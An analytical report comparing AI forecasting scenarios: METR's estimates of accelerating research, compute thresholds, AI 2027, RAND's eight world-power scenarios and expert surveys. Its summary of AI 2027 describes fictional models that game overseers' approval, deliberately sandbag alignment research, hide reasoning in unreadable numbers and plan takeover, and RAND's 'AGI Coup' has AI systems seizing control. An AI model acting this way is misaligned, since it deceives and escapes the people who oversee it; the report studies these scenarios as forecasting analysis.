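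METR's figure of two and the Centre's threshold of three measure different things. METR estimated how fast the models improve, while the Centre's threshold is for how fast the research process runs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why the figure for the research process should be higher. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Better models come from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If total progress doubles to four units and computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so researchers must improve them three times as fast as before. Cotra puts this speedup at about two to three times.

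The researchers' work must speed up even more because they also need computing power for experiments, which AI assistance does not supply. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing power matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour. Doubling output therefore requires 2² = 4 times the labour, and tripling it requires 3² = 9 times. Cotra raises the nine to roughly ten because researchers moving this fast use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

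| What the speed-up might measure | Estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 | Threefold? |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the models | About 2 times (METR) | No |
| Discovery of better algorithms | 2 to 3 times (Cotra) | Borderline |
| Researchers' labour | About 10 times (Cotra) | Yes |

The Centre's phrase, "the entire AI R&D process", fits the middle row best, since the process includes experiments as well as labour. On that reading, Anthropic was at or just below the threshold in autumn 2026. The case for "yes" is a little stronger than the estimate alone would imply, because the Centre asks what agents *could* do, whether or not anyone deploys them fully. The evidence for other companies is weaker. Although the threshold is numerical, it needs a more exact definition, because the answer for a single laboratory differs across the three readings.

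Officials might also be unable to tell when a company had crossed it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at the released models could conclude that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump, and that only the unreleased models show the acceleration. Even a company can be slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

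The Centre chose METR's RE-Bench, a public benchmark, to track automated research in its graphs. RE-Bench gives an AI system seven research tasks and scores the result from 0 for the starting solution to 1 for a strong reference solution, with higher scores possible. The best average in 2024 was 0.75, and the Centre expected the test to stop being informative somewhat below 1.7. RE-Bench measures skill at set tasks, but Anthropic argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills are also becoming harder to measure as they improve.

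METR's estimate still helps to compare the scenarios. In The Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, whereas METR found that it was accelerating. In Big AI, agents make progress 1.5 times as fast as in 2024 by early 2026, which is between METR's estimates of 1.4 times for all developers and 1.9 times for Anthropic. But in Big AI, this help speeds up engineering while overall progress stays moderate, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. The scenario's later years therefore look less well supported than its beginning.

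### Training compute as a measure of capability

The other measure in the Centre's graphs is the computing power used in each year's largest training run, partly as a proxy for how capable models are. The Centre starts from an estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for 2024 and multiplies it by a yearly growth rate, which starts between 2.5 times in The Plateau and 3.5 in Take-off and falls over time. The largest run of 2025 is therefore about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in The Plateau and 1.6 × 10²⁷ in Take-off. Both exceed the 10²⁷ FLOP that defines a powerful open-weight model, even though AI disappoints in The Plateau.

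Figures from Anthropic cast doubt on how closely such numbers track capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Kaplan adds that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Outsiders had usually estimated more. A model could therefore have been among the best in the world with less than a tenth of the Centre's computing threshold.

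A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the remark covers *most* of the models, so the strongest may have used more. The remark also doesn't show that the Centre was wrong about the size of the largest run anywhere. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since laboratories need it for experiments as well as for final training runs. The Centre had also warned that capability does not rise strictly in line with computing power, partly because algorithms can become more efficient.

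It did not apply that warning to its core factors. The Centre for Future Generations cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times more efficient every year. That is ninefold in two years, so a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 would match one trained with 10²⁷ in 2025. Each year, stronger models therefore fall below a fixed threshold. If a company published the weights of a leading model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, criminals could use it for everything the Centre feared, but the factor "powerful open-weight models" would still be "no".

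The laws in the stories have the same weakness. In both The Agent Economy and Decentralised Mayhem, the United States bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That ban would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN sees a similar problem for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous systems. The Centre's definition of a multilateral agreement is less affected by this problem than its definition of an open-weight model, because it allows the signatories to set their limit by risk or capability instead of compute.

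Kaplan discusses one possible replacement, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and exceed each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms, which a count of calculations does not. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how much they speed up AI research.

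## AI 2027 and RAND's scenarios of world power: one kind of factor in the lead

*Automated AI R&D*, in which AI systems do a large share of the research that produces better AI, was one of nine core factors for the Centre for Future Generations. This development factor drives almost every event in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a single storyline with two endings published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published eight scenarios about which countries would gain power from AGI, which give the leading role to a landscape factor instead.

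### Writing the story forwards

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a shorter scenario, "What 2026 looks like", in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he expected models to reason step by step in text, the United States to restrict exports of AI chips, and training runs to cost $100 million. He founded the AI Futures Project to produce the promised sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

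The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and repeated the process. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises may have shared some of the biases of Intelligence Rising, whose rules made a race likely.

Most of the planners described so far chose their factors first and then gave each one a value. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues instead asked at each date what would probably happen next. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so the scenario is partly a forecast that readers can check against events.

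### How automated research drives the plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. It builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. The authors measure the speedup with an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks of ordinary research on algorithms that the company completes in one week. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take but excludes progress from using more computing power.

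| Date in the story | Multiplier | State of OpenBrain's research |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 writes code well but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | 3 | Each researcher manages a team of Agent-2 copies |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 is better than the best human programmers, and far faster |
| June 2027 | 10 | Most of the human staff can no longer contribute usefully |
| August 2027 | 25 | The White House realises that AI now dominates AI research |
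| September 2027 | 50 | Each copy of Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person |

The supply of labour grows much faster than the multiplier. In September 2027, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, but algorithms improve only 50 times as fast as normal because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Overall progress speeds up even less, because about half of it normally comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast.

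The main political events follow from this acceleration. China steals Agent-2 because its own weaker models are slowing its research. OpenBrain keeps its best systems in-house, where they are most useful, and the public sees only cheaper or older ones. OpenBrain promised to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute before "deployment", but it defined deployment as external release, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3.

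### The five supporting forecasts

The AI Futures Project backed the story with separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security.

The compute forecast in AI 2027 largely extends existing trends. In the story, OpenBrain trains its public model Agent-0 with 10²⁷ FLOP, and its new data centres make 10²⁸ possible. Kaplan's figures for the Claude models suggest that a leading model could need far less compute. This would change the plot only to a limited extent, because OpenBrain is mainly short of computing power for experiments.

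The timelines forecast estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doubling continues to speed up, by March 2027 AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. The forecast then adjusts for differences between METR's tasks and real work.

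This method has a serious gap, since nobody knows what length of task corresponds to fully automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and prefer to start from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, so an uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2 after one doubling and to 3 after another.

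The takeoff forecast covers what happens after the superhuman coder. For each step, the authors estimate how long people would need without AI's help, then divide that time by how much AI speeds up the work. To use made-up numbers, a step that would take people four years would take about five months if AI sped up the work 10 times on average. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and leads to superintelligence by December. The authors considered it plausible that progress in 2027 could be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe.

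The forecast of AI goals has the least evidence behind it. AI 2027 reports no consensus on what goals advanced systems would have, so it follows one hypothesis. In the scenario, OpenBrain rewards its models for success at difficult tasks but can check their honesty only in narrow areas. Agent-3 learns to do what looks good to its overseers. Agent-4 works against them and plans to design a successor loyal to itself.

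In AI 2027, security determines how long OpenBrain can keep its lead. Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2 in under two hours, taking about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers. OpenBrain had guarded against criminal gangs but was not ready for an attack by a determined state.

### The simplified world around the laboratory

Few actors in the landscape of *AI 2027* have any influence. One American company leads, and one Chinese company, DeepCent, matters as a rival because Beijing merges its national effort around it. An open-weight model matches Agent-0 in early 2026, but open models play little part after that. Europe protests from outside, and Chinese proposals for arms control fail.

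Public opinion is hostile but has little effect for a long time. Ten thousand people protest in Washington in late 2026, and by July 2027 OpenBrain's net approval rating is minus 35 percentage points. The White House responds with job training and unemployment insurance while it tries to win the race. The balancing loop in Ånestrand's model, in which public fear leads to regulation that slows development, therefore starts very late. The economy does not slow development either, since the stock market booms and investors keep funding it.

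These are reasonable guesses for a single story. But AI 2027 gives a range of speeds only for the technology, so a reader cannot tell how much the result depends on other factors, such as a president who defers to advisers from the technology industry.

### The decision in October 2027

The safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some of this work, as if it had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also detect frequent thoughts about deception and takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation. A whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company.

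The committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4 internally. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3 and build a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario splits here into its two endings, "race" and "slowdown". Automated research has been the main force in the story so far, but about a dozen people decide how it ends, and much of their argument is about DeepCent, a foreign rival.

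*AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040, sums up the outcomes of *AI 2027* as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Extinction must be the outcome of the race ending, because people keep control in the slowdown ending.

AI 2027's two endings do not carry equal weight as forecasts. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the course that seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they started from the outcome that people stay in control and looked for the most likely way to reach it. They say they do not recommend either path as a whole, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

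### Ten plausible steps

The main criticism of such a story, which also applies to Ånestrand's leak scenario, is that a chain of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Detail makes this easy to overlook, because a vivid account tends to feel more likely than a vague one.

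The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent, because fast progress in AI would make many of them more likely at once. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that each step has a 98% chance if progress is fast and a 62% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance of all ten is about 41%. Multiplying ten 80% chances to get 11% would be right if 80% were the chance of each step *given* that the earlier ones had happened. A critic therefore has to say whether 80% is the overall chance of each step or its chance given the earlier ones.

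In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working out even if a particular one is unlikely. Critics of a concrete path also have to name the step they reject. Lifland and his co-authors invited readers to write their own scenarios, branching off wherever the original first seemed to go wrong, and planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes.

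In March 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's models stop writing out their reasoning and begin passing themselves long lists of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 concedes that if models still reasoned honestly in English, people would notice misalignment much more easily and the story would be more hopeful. A critic who rejects this step can then argue that the October committee would have much better evidence.

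But the reply does not help a reader who finds every step fairly likely. Someone who gives each of ten steps an 80% chance rejects none of them and may still think the whole story improbable. That reader should ask which steps the conclusion depends on. The stock market could fall in 2026 without changing the argument much. The theft of Agent-2 matters more, because without it DeepCent would probably be further behind and the committee would have less reason to hurry.

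### How the authors' dates have moved

When AI 2027 was published, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, the most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2029.

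Later updates use different milestones, so not all the dates are directly comparable. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is roughly the equivalent for all of AI research.

| Date of statement | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027 in the story; Lifland's own median was 2030 |
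| July 2025 | The median from their forecast moves back 1.5 years |
| Around the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves forward to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

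AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports the move in April. Two months earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the story. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, by the same arithmetic, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

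The latest change followed METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which they judge to be five months ahead of the story. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The lead looks smaller when calculated from the scenario's own round numbers. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, a total multiplier of 1.7 requires an algorithmic multiplier of (2 × 1.7) − 1 = 2.4. The scenario reaches an algorithmic multiplier of 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic in November 2026 would be at most two months ahead of the scenario.

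The new forecast also depends heavily on one estimate for one company. Even the most aggressive version of the authors' model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November, and they could not establish why it had failed. When they adjusted the model to fit the new figure, its median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from the speed-up that workers report gave a date of mid-2028. The evidence has clearly moved towards the original story, but the two dates are still more than a year apart.

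### RAND's eight scenarios

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that people can. They reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including former policymakers. They chose scenarios with large effects, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation.

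The main factor in RAND's scenarios is how centralised AGI development is, with either several actors in a close race or one in the lead. This is close to the concentration axis in the Centre for Future Generations' public summary. RAND's other axis is the result, which has four values, so the grid has eight scenarios.

| Result | Several actors in a close race | One actor in the lead |
|---|---|---|
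| The United States gains power | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** allies share AGI and deny chips to rivals | **The New '90s:** Washington controls AGI and rivals trail by more than a year |
| Its adversaries gain power | **Cold War 2:** China reaches rough parity | **Authoritarian Advantage:** AGI strengthens surveillance and central control, and China spreads its influence |
| Both lose power | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and radicals all have it | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems made by a few companies cooperate to take control |
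| Development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty that both powers secretly evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears permanent inferiority and risks war |

Pavel and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends crucially on how centralised AI development is. Either the United States or an adversary could gain a very large advantage if there is one leader, while having many developers might lead to shared governance or to states struggling against newly powerful private groups.

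The grid cannot establish this conclusion, because each of the four results appears under both values of centralisation, and other assumptions decide which one follows. In the coalition scenario, defence against AI-assisted attacks keeps pace with offence, so the United States can let its companies and allies use AGI widely. In The New '90s, AI is better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the government takes control. The two scenarios therefore differ in the balance between offence and defence as well as in centralisation, and the first difference partly causes the second.

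Technology also separates Cold War 2, where AGI needs expensive data centres, from The Wild Frontier, where it is cheap to build. Alignment succeeds in The New '90s and fails in The AGI Coup. The report explains these assumptions after each scenario, which lets readers challenge them. But it does not vary them one at a time, so readers cannot tell what would happen if, for example, AGI were cheap but defence had the advantage.

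The fourth result, a halt, fits its scenarios badly. The report defines a halt as having no impact on geopolitics, since AGI never arrives. But The Corked Bottle includes an inspection treaty and mutual cheating, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing the expectation of AGI alone brings China and the United States close to war. Both scenarios belong in the study because states may act before AGI exists.

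### Who gains power in AI 2027

*AI 2027* allows few answers to RAND's question. The race ending resembles The AGI Coup. The slowdown ending is closer to The New '90s, but with less confidence that the people in charge will use their power well. Cold War 2 is a stage on the way to both endings. Nothing resembles The Wild Frontier, because scarce computing power limits the best AI to a few actors. If AGI proved cheap to build, the October committee could stop Agent-4 but not prevent others from building an equivalent.

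Allied governments would also learn little about their options from *AI 2027*, where allies mostly receive limited information and complain when they discover how limited it was. In RAND's coalition scenario, the United States needs Japan, South Korea and others to keep chips and chip-making equipment from its rivals, which gives those countries bargaining power.

RAND's work also has a gap, because its results count the United States as one actor even though it mentions the relationship between government and industry as an important influence. "The United States gains power" could mean that its voters, its president or a company gains power. In *AI 2027*, the White House worries that OpenBrain's aims may differ from the country's and considers replacing the company's chief executive. A planner could split RAND's result in two, according to whether elected officials can overrule the developer.

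### How fast RAND's leads would grow

*AI 2027* aims to predict when AI will surpass people and by what steps. RAND's scenarios have no dates and do not vary the speed of takeoff, although Pavel and colleagues say that a rapid takeoff would give states little time to adapt. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise examines competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. Leaving out timing keeps such work useful to readers who disagree about timelines, but the value of a lead depends on how fast AI advances.

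*AI 2027* puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. At a multiplier of 1.5, that is nine months of ordinary research on algorithms. By October 2027 DeepCent is only two months behind, but OpenBrain's multiplier was about 25 in August and 50 in September, so the gap is now 25 + 50 = 75 months of ordinary research, or more than six years. On RAND's grid, the two companies would look like close competitors if their gap were measured in calendar time, even though OpenBrain would be far ahead in capability.

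The committee may have more than two months to decide, even though DeepCent is described as "two months behind". DeepCent's multiplier in August was 10. If it stayed there, DeepCent would need seven and a half months to do 75 months of research, even if OpenBrain stopped completely. Better models or stolen secrets would shorten that time.

RAND's war scenario depends on speed in the same way. In *AI 2027*, Taiwan's main chipmaker still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, and hawks in Beijing urge action against the island. A blockade would cut off new chips but leave OpenBrain's existing data centres running, and superintelligence is only four months away in the race ending, so China would probably have acted too late. If takeoff were five times slower, the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would become almost four years, and OpenBrain could lose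 its lead without new chips.

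## RAND's 2026 review: capability, deployment and social change as stages

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), distinguishes between what AI systems exist, what people use and what has changed in society. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself, so whether AGI has "arrived" depends on which of the three is meant. The eight scenarios of world power also come from RAND but have different authors.

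### Three stages of one capability

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- Capability: a system that can do something exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: people use that capability widely in products or in their work, but society has not yet changed much.
- Societal transformation: the capability begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

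A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. They disagree only if the researcher also thinks the effects would follow quickly.

The intervals between stages can be long. American factories became measurably more productive two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. But software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A sufficiently capable AI system might also help people install it, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that AI will follow the old intervals.

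The stages resemble the 2019 scheme's development, deployment and landscape. Development leads up to the first capable system, both lists include deployment, and societal transformation is a change in the landscape. However, the stages follow one another, while factors in all three of Avin's categories act together throughout. The table uses the example of an AI that can do a junior accountant's job to show factors that could bring each stage forward or delay it.

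| Stage | Development factor | Deployment factor | Landscape factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system can do the job | Supply of computing power | Developers' use of earlier models to write code | Export controls on chips |
| Many firms use it | Errors that remain after training | Price, and safeguards for clients' data | Rules on who may sign accounts |
| Accountants' jobs or wages change | Newer models that need less checking | Share of the work that firms hand over | Clients' trust, and demand for accounts |

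A planner can use the stages to say when something happens and the categories to look for reasons why.

A capability can also skip the deployment stage. An unreleased model that could break into foreign military networks might change relations between states before anyone outside the laboratory had used it. Use by a laboratory's own staff is as hard to classify here as it was in Avin's scheme, because it is not wide deployment but may speed up research more than a public release would.

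Sarma and colleagues considered defining AGI by inputs, such as the amount of computing used in training, which officials can observe more easily than capability. They kept inputs only as a supplementary rule of thumb, because the same inputs can produce systems with different abilities and developers could stay just below a threshold.

### Three disputes among experts

Some disagreement about AGI disappears once forecasters say which stage they mean. Sarma and colleagues trace much of the rest to disputes over capability, diffusion and takeoff.

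The capability dispute is about whether developers can reach AGI by giving present methods more data and computing power. Supporters point out that models have improved predictably as training has grown over several orders of magnitude. Critics reply that language models have no internal model of the physical world and reason poorly about causes. They also say developers may run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Some critics add that present systems could not invent the method that would replace them, so people would have to.

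Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost at least $10 billion. They would test whether the resulting models can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. This is a good test, but there is no need to wait for runs of that size, since Kaplan attributes most recent progress to better algorithms.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy and society. People who expect fast diffusion argue that very capable systems could adapt to each organisation and solve the problems that normally delay adoption. People who expect slow diffusion point to regulation, legal liability, public opposition and the time it takes to build factories and robots. Sarma and colleagues call the second group "economic skeptics" and note that these skeptics may still expect AGI soon.

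The takeoff dispute is about how fast AI will improve after it matches people at important mental tasks. Some experts expect gradual improvement over years, with visible effects along the way. Others think automated research could compress years of progress into weeks or months, perhaps before outsiders notice. A third group expects shortages of hardware, data or new ideas to slow progress for a decade or more, even after AI automates research.

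The share of AI research done by AI systems would be the most direct evidence on takeoff. But a rising share would not prove that progress was speeding up, since companies may need more automation just to maintain their pace. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This estimate avoids the problem because it measures the results of the research.

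The disputes over capability and takeoff both concern RAND's first stage, while diffusion covers both deployment and social change. Combining those two stages is a weakness, because people can use a tool widely without benefiting from it. In a METR trial that the review describes, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A count of users would have shown successful deployment, and a survey of their opinions would have shown higher productivity. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the difference between use and benefit still matters.

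In the review, Sarma and colleagues largely assume that investment and technical progress will continue. They accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could cause a long stagnation, but they do not develop that case. The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario is more useful for exploring it.

### The 69-year gap

The review cites a survey by Grace and colleagues in which respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and that labour would be fully automated by 2116. The gap between these dates seems to measure the delay between capability and deployment, since Sarma and colleagues write that the later date "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If so, the respondents expected full deployment to come 69 years after AI became capable of every task.

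The survey's wording contradicts this. In both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." They defined full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines that did the work better and more cheaply than people. Both dates therefore belong to RAND's first stage, and the gap between them does not measure a delay in deployment.

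Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap. If the two questions refer to the same event, the difference comes from framing. Before asking about all occupations, the researchers asked about lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and asked respondents to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues also suggested that some respondents had thought about adoption despite the instruction. In that case the 2116 date would include some expected delay in adoption, but there is no way to tell how much.

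Survey respondents also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. At the same pace, reaching human level would take a median of 19 more years. That is much closer to the direct forecast of 24 years for all tasks than to the forecast of 93 years for all occupations.

Later in the review, Sarma and colleagues themselves treat the 69 years as a framing effect. But they misquote the question about tasks there. They use a definition from an older survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which machines need only match a typical person in most professions.

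Sarma and colleagues disclose that three language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the human researchers gave direction, checked facts and revised the text. The researchers found invented references and misattributed quotations in the drafts, and each of the four authors checked every reference before publication. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model or a person misread the 2116 date. The reference was real and the number was correct, so catching the mistake required comparing the summary's explanation with the question that respondents answered.

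A survey could measure the delay by asking the same people for two dates, such as when AI will be able to do all of a bookkeeper's work and when half of the firms that employ bookkeepers will use it for that.

### Newer surveys

Grace and colleagues collected these answers in October 2023, so they reflect what researchers thought more than three years ago. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

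The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming AGI does arrive this century must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057.

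These dates are not directly comparable with those of Grace and colleagues. The newer survey excludes physical work and lets AI cost up to five times as much as human labour, which makes its definition of AGI easier to meet. But the system must also be commercially available, and a majority of the panel must agree that it is AGI. The definition therefore combines capability with the beginning of deployment, so OpenBrain's Agent-4 would not count while the company kept it for its own use.

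The choice of respondents also matters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its survey about 2025 gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Their accuracy in predicting 2025 benchmark results tests only their short-term predictions about capability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* shows more clearly how far experts separate capability from its effects. Economists gave a 47% chance that the "moderate" scenario, in which AI can run partly autonomous research laboratories, would best describe progress by 2030. They gave a 14% chance to the "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks.

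The study also surveyed AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030, but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%, compared with the usual medium-term forecast of 2.0%. Over five years, that difference would make the economy about 2.5% larger. These respondents therefore expected a long interval between AI becoming capable and AI transforming the economy, although this too is a forecast.

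### Does deployment set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of social change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. Two of them had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI was "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet.

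Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug needs four years of discovery and six of trials. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 6.4, and even instant discovery would leave six years of trials. If regulators also found a safe way to halve the length of trials, the total would fall to 3.4 years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis and then ask whether institutions could change to remove it.

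Others expect automated research to make ordinary diffusion matter less. If AI produces much better AI, the resulting systems might redesign a firm's work, write the software it needs and train its staff. Competition between firms and between countries would add pressure to adopt these systems. Kapoor and colleagues attribute a strong version of this view to many heads of AI companies and to some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they think capability will decide the outcome.

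Better AI could remove many obstacles that come from a shortage of skill or labour, such as old software or untrained staff, but it would have less effect on those that depend on time or consent. A trial of a drug's effects after five years takes five years unless regulators accept another kind of evidence, and a patient can refuse treatment by a machine however good the machine is. The slow-diffusion view is therefore more convincing for medicine than for office software.

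It is less convincing for security. A government could use one powerful system for cyberattacks without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganise. But even national power may depend on diffusion in the long run. Sarma and colleagues cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries best able to spread a technology through their economies, which were not always the ones that pioneered it. RAND's scenarios of world power vary who leads in developing AGI, but do not separately vary how well countries spread it through their economies.

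Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that automated research is as close as many forecasts suggest. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. These findings are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic because that estimate covers well-specified tasks. A company could improve its models quickly with AI that is good at engineering but poor at choosing research questions, at least until a lack of new ideas held it back.

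To study the dispute, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking eight experts and ten superforecasters how fast AI would progress and how society would change under several hypothetical conditions. The sample is too small to settle the dispute, but conditional questions are useful because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can still compare what they expect to happen once it does.

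Evidence from 2026 shows AI's capabilities advancing faster than its use. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey on 20 April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

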